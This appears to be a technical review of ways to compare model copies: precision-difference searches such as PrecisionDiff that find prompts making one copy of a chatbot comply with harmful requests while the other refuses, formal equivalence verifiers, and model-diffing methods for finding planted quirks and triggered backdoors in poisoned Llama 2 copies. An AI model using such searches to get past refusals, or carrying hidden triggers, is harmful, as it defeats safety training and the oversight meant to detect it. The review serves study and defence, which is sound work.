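PrecisionDiff decides whether two answers differ in substance by checking whether the first sentence of each is a refusal. This ignores harmless differences in wording, but it is crude. An answer that opens by agreeing and then says nothing harmful counts as compliance, and one that refuses first and then gives harmful details counts as a refusal.

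Within 500 rounds, the search found a disagreement for an average of 84% of requests between BF16 and FP16, 83% between BF16 and 16-bit integers, and nearly all between 16-bit and 8-bit integers. The table compares this search with others on BF16 versus FP16, with a limit of 200 rounds.

| Search | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (random mutation guided by feedback) | 8% | 0% |
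| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| GCG on the FP16 copy alone | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

GCG can reach 50% on Vicuna because its search moves one copy across the boundary from refusing to complying, and the other copy may still refuse for a few rounds. PrecisionDiff tries to stay at the boundary, which gives it more chances to find disagreements, but each round takes nearly twice as long because it runs both copies.

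### What the success rates measure

Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that more than two thirds of harmful requests can get past a model's safety training "solely by changing inference precision". Every successful request also contained tokens that the search had optimised for that pair of copies, and the search needed to succeed only once in up to 500 rounds. The rates measure how often the search can find a near-tie, not how often changing the precision turns a refusal into compliance.

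The results also don't show that FP16 makes a model less safe. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that FP16 had to refuse and BF16 had to comply, the average success rate was about 65%, compared with 74% in the original direction. The researchers describe BF16 as the higher-precision format, but FP16 rounds more finely, and Du and colleagues found that its outputs were closer to those of FP32.

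With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the rates mostly rose to between 90% and 100%. But when refusing and complying are almost equally likely, sampling can make even a single copy of the model refuse once and comply the next time, so the difference in precision may not explain the rise.

### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues measured where the copies' internal values diverged. The differences jumped mainly in the input layer, parts of the early attention layers, and the last normalisation and output layers. They suggest keeping those parts at higher precision and quantising the rest, but they didn't test this. Their measure is the average difference between values, with no adjustment for the size of those values, so it also jumps wherever a layer's outputs are larger.

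Du and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind. They recalculated the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. On maths problems, this raised the share of TinyLlama's answers that were identical in BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63%, and added less than 4% to the running time. Using FP32 for more of the network lowered the share to 44%. The benefit disappeared when the model processed eight or more prompts at once.

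Wang and colleagues also suggest doing safety training on quantised models. They base this on Guanaco, which was trained with 4-bit weights and which they say had the lowest success rates. But in their results, Llama-2's rates were lower for all three pairs of precisions.

### How often answers change on ordinary prompts

The prompts PrecisionDiff finds probably don't resemble ordinary prompts. Its objective has no penalty for unnatural text, and GCG tends to return gibberish without one. Random search found almost no disagreements about refusals, which suggests that such disagreements are rare without optimisation.

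Researchers have measured other disagreements without a search, using standard benchmark questions. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests a quantised vision-language model on benchmark questions about pictures.

| Study | Model and precisions | What changed | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Six models, BF16 and FP16 | Any part of the text | 49–100% |
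| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, BF16 and FP16 | Maths answer, between right and wrong | 19% |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, BF16 and FP16 | Maths answer, between right and wrong | 2% |
| Khan and T | Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit and 8-bit | Multiple-choice answer | 5.0% |
| Khan and T | Qwen3-0.6B, 8-bit and 4-bit | Multiple-choice answer | 50.6% |
| Saha and colleagues | Vision-language model, original and 4-bit | Answer about a picture | 2.9% |

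The wording changes far more often than the substance. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs in BF16 and FP16, the two texts were identical for only 26% of problems, but the test result was the same for 98%. The 50.6% figure is an extreme case because the model is tiny and the rounding method is basic. That model's accuracy fell to 37%, so an ordinary test would have revealed the damage.

Accuracy is less useful for finding differences when changes in both directions cancel out. Qwen2.5-3B's 19% consisted of nine maths problems that only the BF16 copy solved and ten that only the FP16 copy solved, so the copies' scores differed by one point, at 27% and 28%. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two copies both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%.

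Quantisation can also change many of a model's answers while raising its accuracy. In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026), one quantisation method raised average accuracy on a set of medical questions from 31.8% to 36.8%, but the quantised models gave the same answers as the original models only 48.7% of the time.

### Fragile answers and systematic shifts

The two copies come from the same training, so any difference between them is due to precision. A disagreement search on such a pair therefore mainly reveals which answers a small numerical change can alter. In Du and colleagues' tests on maths problems, the median gap between TinyLlama's top two logits was about 0.00001 where the BF16 and FP16 texts diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched points in texts that stayed the same. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) likewise reports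 that the model was uncertain about most of the answers that changed.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), however, found a few images that the original classifier labelled with high confidence and its 8-bit copy labelled differently. A search for near-ties, like DiffChaser's, would tend to miss these.

The number of changed answers depends mostly on how far the outputs move, regardless of the cause. Felicio compared 19 language models with 802 altered copies, some quantised, some with weights removed and some with random noise added. The share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, and grew with the square root of the KL divergence. Halving a small alteration halves the number of changed tokens but cuts the KL divergence to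 a quarter. This is another reason to prefer an absolute difference to KL when two models are nearly alike.

Rounding can shift a model's behaviour more often in one direction than the other. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 existing jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a chatbot's refusals, to Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-bit copy. The judged outcome changed for 67 of them, with 54 going from complying to refusing and 13 going the other way. If rounding had only settled near-ties at random, the split would have been about even. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious in general and no better at recognising harm.

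To test whether any errors of that size would cause the same shift, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise. The average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and halving them roughly halved it. Another 4-bit format, which rounds differently, caused no clear shift. In a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding made harmful answers more common, but only when the experimenter supplied the first words of a compliant reply.

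Near-ties could explain these shifts. If complying has a logit of 5.02 and refusing 5.00 on many prompts, an error that lowers the logit for complying by 0.03 every time turns all of them into refusals. A particular set of rounding errors can therefore change a model's behaviour slightly but consistently, much as a little extra training might. PrecisionDiff would be a poor way to detect such a shift, since it can find near-ties that rounding tips in either direction. Kaya detected the shift by giving both copies the same fixed prompts and counting the changes in each direction.

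## Proving how far apart two small networks can be

Two networks may still disagree on some input even if a search fails to find one, as DeepXplore's did on two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image. For small networks, a program called a verifier can settle the question within a chosen range of inputs by calculating how far apart the two networks' outputs can get.

### What a failed search shows

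Take two networks with a single input x between 0 and 1:

N₁(x) = x  and  N₂(x) = x + 10·max(0, x − 0.9)

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and all the verifiers below work on networks built from it. The two networks agree exactly up to x = 0.9, then the difference N₂ − N₁ rises steeply to 1 at x = 1.

The difference and its gradient are both zero below 0.9, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves. A uniformly random start therefore fails nine times in ten. Ten random starts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and it takes 29 starts to bring that below 5%. The problem gets much worse with more inputs. If two networks differed only where five inputs were all above 0.9, only one random start in 100,000 would land in that region.

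A search can also stop at a local maximum. Suppose N₂ had an extra term, max(0, 0.2 − x). A search starting anywhere below 0.2 would then move to x = 0, where the difference is 0.2, only a fifth of the largest difference. It would stay there because every small step away lowers the difference.

The largest difference a search finds is only a lower bound on the largest difference that exists. A failed search is some evidence that large differences are rare or hard to reach from the starting points, but it can't rule them out. Someone could also plant a difference that no efficient search can find.

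We can find the exact maximum in the example by splitting the ReLU into its two cases. If x is at most 0.9, the ReLU outputs 0, so the difference is 0. If x is at least 0.9, the difference is 10x − 9. Both are straight lines, which are highest at one end of their range, so the maximum is 1, at x = 1. This calculation covers every input between 0 and 1, whereas a test covers only one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) draws the same distinction.

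With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier first quickly calculates bounds on the output that may be too wide but are never too narrow. If these bounds don't give an answer, it splits one ReLU into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each.

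### Joining two networks like two circuits

Chip designers face a similar problem when they simplify a circuit and must check that it still computes the same outputs. They join the old and new circuits into a larger circuit called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and an XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs, giving 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. A solver then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

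For example, "not (a and b)" and "(not a) or (not b)" agree on all four inputs, so their miter always outputs 0. If a designer mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or" in the second circuit, the miter outputs 1 for a = 1 and b = 0.

*EquivFusion* (2026) applies equivalence checking to circuits designed from code in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. In one experiment, the solver proved that a circuit matched its PyTorch specification when both used 8-bit inputs and outputs. With 32-bit outputs, it found that they did not match.

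Neural network verifiers join two networks in the same way but measure how much the outputs differ, because they rarely match exactly. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) feed the same input to both networks and use a verifier to check whether any allowed input makes the outputs differ by at least α. They then raise or lower α, halving the remaining range each time. For N₁ and N₂, starting from a range of 0 to 2, the verifier finds such an input for α = 1, then proves that none exists for 1.5 or for 1.25. The largest difference must therefore be between 1 and 1.25.

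### Why verifiers track the difference directly

A verifier built for single networks might bound N₁ and N₂ separately. N₁ lies between 0 and 1 and N₂ between 0 and 2, so these bounds put N₂ − N₁ between −1 and 2. The difference can't reach −1, because that would require N₂ = 0 and N₁ = 1, and x can't be both 0 and 1.

Bounding the difference directly avoids this. N₂ − N₁ is 10·max(0, x − 0.9), and x − 0.9 is at most 0.1, so the exact bounds on the difference are 0 and 1.

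Cutting the input range into pieces also tightens the separate bounds, but slowly. Proving that N₂ is never more than 0.01 below N₁ takes about 90 pieces, because each piece below 0.9 can be at most 0.01 wide. Cutting five inputs that finely would give about six billion boxes.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) showed how serious this problem is by testing whether verifiers could prove that a network always gives the same output as an identical copy of itself. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, another verifier, could not have proved it in any amount of time. ReluDiff, which tracks the difference between the two networks, proved it in less than a second.

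ReluDiff goes through both networks together, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron outputs a in the first network and a′ in the second, and the next layer multiplies these by weights w and w′. The new difference is

w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the change in weight. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. If all the weights match, it stays at zero.

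ReluDiff distinguishes nine cases at each ReLU, because the ReLU in each network may be always on, always off or undecided over the input region. If both are on, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are off, it becomes zero. If both are undecided, ReluDiff can still bound the difference. For example, if the second ReLU's input is between 0 and 0.1 higher than the first's, its output is also between 0 and 0.1 higher.

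If the final bounds are too wide to prove the property, ReluDiff tests some inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the region in two along one input dimension and tries again. It chooses the dimension with the largest product of two numbers: the width of its range and an upper bound on how much the two networks' gradients differ.

### What ReluDiff proved

Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 networks with copies whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. They tried to prove that one chosen output never differed between a network and its copy by more than a set amount. For the digit networks, this limit was 1, on scores that usually run from −10 to 10. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem.

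| Networks and input region | Hidden neurons | Problems | ReluDiff proved | ReluVal proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel within 3 grey levels | 300 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, every pixel within 3 grey levels | 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, every pixel within 3 grey levels | 4,096 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
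| Digits, three pixels free to take any value | 300–4,096 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On one set of 42 aircraft problems, ReluDiff finished in under a minute, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluVal cut the input regions into over 66 million pieces, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff.

Whether a proof succeeds depends as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network. On the largest network, ReluDiff found a proof for every problem when three pixels could change, but for only 22% when all 784 could change slightly.

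### VeryDiff and three kinds of equivalence

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a newer tool called VeryDiff. VeryDiff writes each value in the two networks as a constant plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1, a form known as a zonotope. Both networks share the variables that describe the input, so the bounds reflect how their values vary together. A third zonotope represents the difference between the two networks' values.

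Teuber and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence, each of which must hold for every input in the region:

- ε-equivalence: the outputs differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: the two networks choose the same class.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: whenever the first network gives a class a probability of at least δ, the second chooses that class.

Tracking differences doesn't help to prove Top-1 equivalence, which might seem the natural choice for classifiers. Even a tiny difference between the networks can change the top class when the first network's top two classes are nearly tied. VeryDiff proved 1% to 2% fewer Top-1 problems with the tracking on than with it off, because the extra calculation took time and brought no benefit.

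Requiring a minimum confidence solves this by guaranteeing a lead. If the first network gives class i a probability of at least δ, its logits satisfy

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ))

for every other class j. At δ = 0.9 the lead is at least 2.2. If VeryDiff can show that no logit changes by more than 1, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the second network must choose the same class.

The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, and NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff. Each speed-up is for the problems that VeryDiff and the other tool both solved.

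| Networks | Property | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by other tool | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ε-equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits | ε-equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Aircraft | ε-equivalence, one output | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Digits | ε-equivalence, one output | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Particle jets | δ-Top-1 equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

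Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings for digits made it spend 80% of its time refining bounds on individual neurons. The second network in each pair was a pruned copy of the first, with some neurons removed. The largest digit network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

The particle-jet networks classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They had only 40 to 160 hidden neurons, but the input regions were much larger, up to three standard deviations from the average input. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 problems. Many of these counterexamples would have been easy to find with an ordinary test, because pruning had cut some networks' accuracy from about 75% to 35%.

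On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because it tries adversarial attacks first. Searching for a counterexample is therefore a sensible first step even for someone who wants a proof, since a single counterexample rules out a proof.

Tracking the difference helps less when the weights are further apart or the networks have more layers. In tests on networks that classify rice, it was more than 100 times faster in the median case than bounding each network separately when the weight differences added up to less than 20, but the advantage shrank as that total grew. It is therefore best suited to comparing a network with a lightly altered copy. Two networks trained separately generally have no matching neurons whose values can be subtracted.

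### Discarding the networks that disagree most

Amir and colleagues did compare separately trained networks, using Marabou, a general verifier. They wanted to predict which of several networks would cope with conditions outside their training. Their hypothesis was that networks that make good decisions make similar ones, while bad networks go wrong in different ways. The procedure is:

1. Start with 16 networks that differ only in the random seed used for training and that all do well under the training conditions.
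2. For each of the 120 pairs, find the largest difference between their outputs over the new range of inputs.
3. Score each network by its average difference from the others.
4. Remove the 25% with the highest scores, recalculate the scores and repeat.

They then simulated all 16 networks in the new conditions to see which ones coped.

| Task | New conditions | Networks that coped | Networks kept |
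|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a cart | A much longer platform | 5 of 16 | 3, all of which coped |
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | A more distant goal, with the car already moving the wrong way | 12 of 16 | 5, all of which coped |
| Aurora: control how fast a computer sends data | Starting at up to 8 times the link's capacity | 7 of 16 | 1, the best of all |
| Aurora, trained on longer episodes | The same | 11 of 16 | 4, all of which coped |

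The last row uses a different removal rule, which cuts at the largest gap between scores.

The Cartpole result is the most convincing, because three networks picked at random would all have been good only about 2% of the time. For five random networks in Mountain Car, the chance was 18%, so Amir and colleagues reran that experiment on every group of two good networks and all four bad ones. The chance of ending up with a good network rose from 33% to 54%.

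Like DeepXplore, the procedure can go wrong when most of the networks share a mistake. In Cartpole, however, 11 of the 16 networks failed and the procedure still removed all 11, which supports the idea that bad networks fail in different ways.

The measure of difference also varied by task. For Aurora it was the maximum of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|. For the other two tasks, where the sign of the output gives the direction of the push, Amir and colleagues considered only inputs on which both networks pushed the same way. They calculated the maximum difference for each direction and used the smaller of the two. This leaves out inputs on which one network pushes left and the other right, which seem the most serious disagreements.

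### Would gradient ascent have been enough?

Amir and colleagues repeated the procedure with gradient attacks instead of the verifier. The table compares the attacks' results with the verifier's for the 120 pairs.

| Task | Attack | Same value | Lower value | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | One gradient step | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora | Many steps | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Aurora, longer episodes | One step | 111 | 9 | 0 |
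| Mountain Car | Many steps, same direction required | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| Cartpole | Many steps, same direction required | 56 | 61 | 3 |

The paper concludes that verification is better than attacks. This is clearly true for Mountain Car and Cartpole, where using the attacks' values led the procedure to keep at least one bad network under all three removal rules. The attacks did much better on Aurora, where the procedure kept only good networks in seven of the nine combinations of attack and removal rule.

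The attacks might also have done better with more starting points. Amir and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of the input range. For N₁ and N₂ that would be x = 0.5, which is on the flat part, so the search would fail every time.

The networks in these experiments had only 48 or 80 hidden neurons, and the verifier had to handle two networks at once. For much larger networks, gradient ascent may be the only practical option.

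### The input region and the worst case

A proof applies only to the specified region of inputs. ReluDiff's digit proofs cover images within three grey levels of 100 test images, so they don't rule out a disagreement on a digit in different handwriting. Extending the region to all possible images would bring back the problem of meaningless noise. One could in principle put an image generator in front of both networks, as some searches do, but the verifier would have to handle the generator too.

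Even within a sensible region, the worst case may never occur. If x never exceeds 0.8 in practice, N₁ and N₂ always agree, although the proved maximum difference of 1 is correct. The Cartpole region has the same weakness because it is a box with separate ranges for position, speed, angle and rotation, and some combinations of these values may never occur.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement by proving that two networks differ by at most ε on at least a given share of the region. N₁ and N₂ differ by more than 0.5 only when x is above 0.95, so they fail a strict test with ε = 0.5 but pass on 95% of the range. The relaxed test would distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, whereas both fail a strict test.

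The guaranteed share can be much lower than the real share. In an example with one input, Li and colleagues' method guarantees that the difference stays within the limit on 23.6% of the range, compared with 13.9% for an earlier method. Calculating the share directly from the same bounds gives 78%. The share measures the size of the region, not how often each input occurs in use.

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic too. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses a solver to check whether a small part of a language model matches a simple program, states that its proofs don't cover every rounding step when the model runs. Teuber and colleagues note a similar limitation in existing tools for comparing networks, so they left quantised networks out of their tests. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore miss the near-ties that PrecisionDiff exploits.

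### How large the networks can be

Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as was already known for ε-equivalence. So no method can be fast on every pair of networks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Some pairs can still be easy to check, especially when their weights are nearly equal.

ReluDiff's largest network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, has about four million weights. The chatbots in the PrecisionDiff experiments have about seven billion, or roughly 1,800 times as many.

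The test problems in 2026 were still small. Li and colleagues used the aircraft networks, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Fukuda and colleagues used the same three kinds of data, plus pictures of traffic signs. Their tool, SABRE, compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs, rather than two networks' outputs on the same input. It splits cases by the sign of the difference at a neuron, which solved more problems than splitting individual ReLUs.

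*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two implementations of a large model carry out the same calculation. It joins their operations into one graph and applies rules that replace groups of operations with equivalent ones. This can confirm that an engineer has reorganised a model's code without changing what it computes, but it doesn't measure how far a fine-tuned model can differ from the original.

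## Planted and hidden differences in language models

Large language models are far too big for these proofs, so researchers test comparison methods on models whose differences they already know. They fine-tune one copy of a model to have a quirk, then check whether a method can find it. Comparing two models to find what changed between them is called model diffing.

### The words on which two models diverge most

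In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues looked for the places where two models' predictions differ most. They had one model answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then ran both models over each answer. They scored every token by the KL divergence between the two predictions divided by the sum of their entropies, as described in the first section. At the highest-scoring tokens, they had each model continue the text 20 times and asked another language model to describe how the continuations differed.

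These were mostly the formatting differences mentioned earlier between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In an answer about anniversary messages, the newer version started its next heading with hash signs in all 20 continuations, while the older version used bold type in all 20.

These differences are real. In a separate count, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one. But the score also favours such formatting habits, because models tend to be very confident about formatting and less so about content. If one model writes a double dollar sign before a formula with probability 0.99 and a single one with probability 0.01, and the other model does the reverse, the score is about 40. Now suppose the models recommend one of four investments. One gives shares a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, while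 the other gives bonds 0.7 and the rest 0.1 each. This difference could matter much more to a user, but it scores only about 0.6 because both models are less certain of their answers.

Kempf and colleagues sampled their prompts, so the result shows only which differences stand out on ordinary prompts. A disagreement search might find other differences, but if it used the same score as its objective, it would tend to favor formatting for the same reason.

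### A planted difference found and another missed

Kempf and colleagues also compared two methods that need only the models' answers. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The second feeds the answers to a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits that model's internal activity into simpler features, to look for features that appear more often in the answers of one of the compared models than in the other's.

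Both methods ran on 1,000 WildChat prompts and two fine-tuned models. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, which also made it give harmful advice on other subjects. The other had learned to assume, without mentioning it, that the user was a woman.

Both methods found the harmful advice. The summarising method described it as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". That description applied to only 3.4% of new prompts, but whenever it applied, it identified the right model. The answers also differed in length, averaging 68 tokens for the fine-tuned model and 496 for the original. This difference was much more common, so ranking the differences by frequency would have put brevity well ahead of harmful advice.

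Neither method found the assumption about gender, although the fine-tuning had worked and the model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. When each model answered each of these prompts 200 times, fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

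This is a good argument for searching over prompts, since one well-chosen question revealed a difference that 1,000 ordinary ones did not. The choice of objective would still matter, because the fine-tuned model also gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. A search for the largest overall difference might well find these side effects before it found the difference involving wedding clothes.

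### When the largest change is a different one

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried to detect backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They used five poisoned copies of Llama 2 that Rando, Croce and colleagues had released for a contest (*Competition Report*, 2024). Each copy refuses harmful requests unless they contain its trigger.

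Their test of KL divergence used only one of these models. It compared the model's predictions for the first word of its answer across different sets of prompts. The divergence between harmless and harmful requests was much smaller when the harmful requests contained the trigger. This is because the model usually began a refusal with "Sorry", while its answers to harmless requests and to triggered ones often began with "Sure". The largest divergence therefore showed where the model refused, and the backdoor made harmful requests look like harmless ones on this measure.

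Comparing two models can still expose the difference, but the trigger is hard to find. On a triggered request, a clean copy would probably begin with "Sorry" and the poisoned copy with "Sure", so the divergence between them would be large.

In another test, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the poisoned model with the model it came from. They measured how much the two models' activations differed on each prompt, and flagged the prompt if the difference was larger than on 98% of ordinary prompts. The table compares this approach with their own method, which uses the weights.

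| Poisoned model | Triggered requests flagged by size of difference | Harmful requests without the trigger flagged by size | Triggered requests flagged using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 100% |

In three of the five models, the activations changed more on harmful requests without the trigger than on those with it. The same training had taught the models both to refuse and to obey the trigger, and the size of the activation change doesn't distinguish one from the other. A search that maximised this change could end on a harmful request without the trigger and miss the backdoor.

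The method that uses the weights subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and calculates the directions in which each layer's output has changed most. It then flags any input whose activations line up unusually strongly with one of those directions. Refusal and the backdoor can appear in separate directions, which probably explains why this method did so much better. However, it only monitors a model in use, so it can't detect a trigger until someone uses it.

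### Activation differences on random text

Some methods look for traces of fine-tuning in text that has nothing to do with it. Unlike DriftScope, they don't have to find an input that brings out the difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculate

δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)]

where hⱼ is the list of activations in the middle layer at the j-th token. The average covers 10,000 random web texts, and j runs over the first five tokens. The researchers use δⱼ in two ways:

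1. They insert it into the model in place of a token's activations and record which words the model then predicts.
2. They add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words predicted from δⱼ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When δⱼ was added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about "cozy cat coffee".

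To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also prompt both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 or more meant the agent had identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Identified the broad aim | Graded 4 or 5 |
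|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unusually easy to interpret. Each model's training texts shared a feature, such as a topic, so the model could fit them better by favouring that feature in all contexts. When Minder and colleagues removed the change along δⱼ, three models they tested did worse on their training texts, and two of them did better on ordinary text.

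The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also contained unrelated text. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrowly trained test models, and the rate would probably be much lower for a typical product update.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned dictionary of internal features to get comparable results on ten such models. The method takes much more work than averaging activations because it requires training on about 200 million tokens.

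### Small differences that recur everywhere

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' outputs on ordinary text. At each position, they subtract the base model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's and list the tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

This is almost the opposite of looking for the point of greatest divergence. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 10,000 at every position in a text. The token's logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the others, which could easily put it on the list every time. But the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.0004, because the model still almost never writes the word. A search for high KL divergence would therefore miss a change that counting reveals.

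*Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the activation method in every mixture of training data tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. An agent given its list of tokens was also better at identifying the purpose of the training. For a different model, which had many planted biases, the list contained words related to about a third of them.

Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python code, one group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Formatting shows up clearly here too, but grouping separates it from the content.

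Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in work at the interpretability company Goodfire, make small differences visible by amplifying them while the model writes. Before choosing each token, the method replaces the fine-tuned model's logits with

ℓ(amplified) = ℓ(fine-tuned) + α·[ℓ(fine-tuned) − ℓ(base)]

where α sets the strength. Suppose a model has two possible continuations, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful one's logit is 10 lower in the base model and 7 lower after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model chooses it about once in 1,100 attempts. With α = 1 the gap shrinks to 4, and the harmful continuation appears about once in 56 attempts. With α = 2 the gap is 1 and it appears 27% of the time. A tester can then see a rare behaviour in a few dozen samples, without changing the prompt at all.

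However, amplification also boosts every other token that fine-tuning made slightly more likely. Kocher and colleagues point out that the strength needed to bring out a very unlikely token may be enough to make the text incoherent. An amplified answer also shows only the direction in which the model has changed. Measuring how often the behaviour occurs requires sampling the unamplified model.

### Testing whether a proposed difference is real

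A language model asked to describe how two sets of answers differ will nearly always come up with something. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore test each proposal on new answers:

1. Group the prompts by subject and have both models answer them.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to propose a difference.
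3. Give another language model the proposal and a single new answer, without revealing which model wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of each model.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the scores separate the two models.

If the researchers tested 135 proposals about two identical models at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by chance. They use a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted proposals at or below 5%.

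In a first experiment, one copy of Gemini was instructed to adopt a particular persona. The method recovered all 36 personas in every run, even though the prompts were about other traits. The personas were relatively easy to find because they came from an instruction rather than training and affected most answers.

The researchers then tested three real changes. The table shows the average number of proposals that passed.

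| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (of 135) | Prompts about people and groups (of 50) | Prompts about common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often mentioned Albania or the Soviet Union in answers on unrelated topics. This is probably a side effect of the editing, since one of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change in this model.

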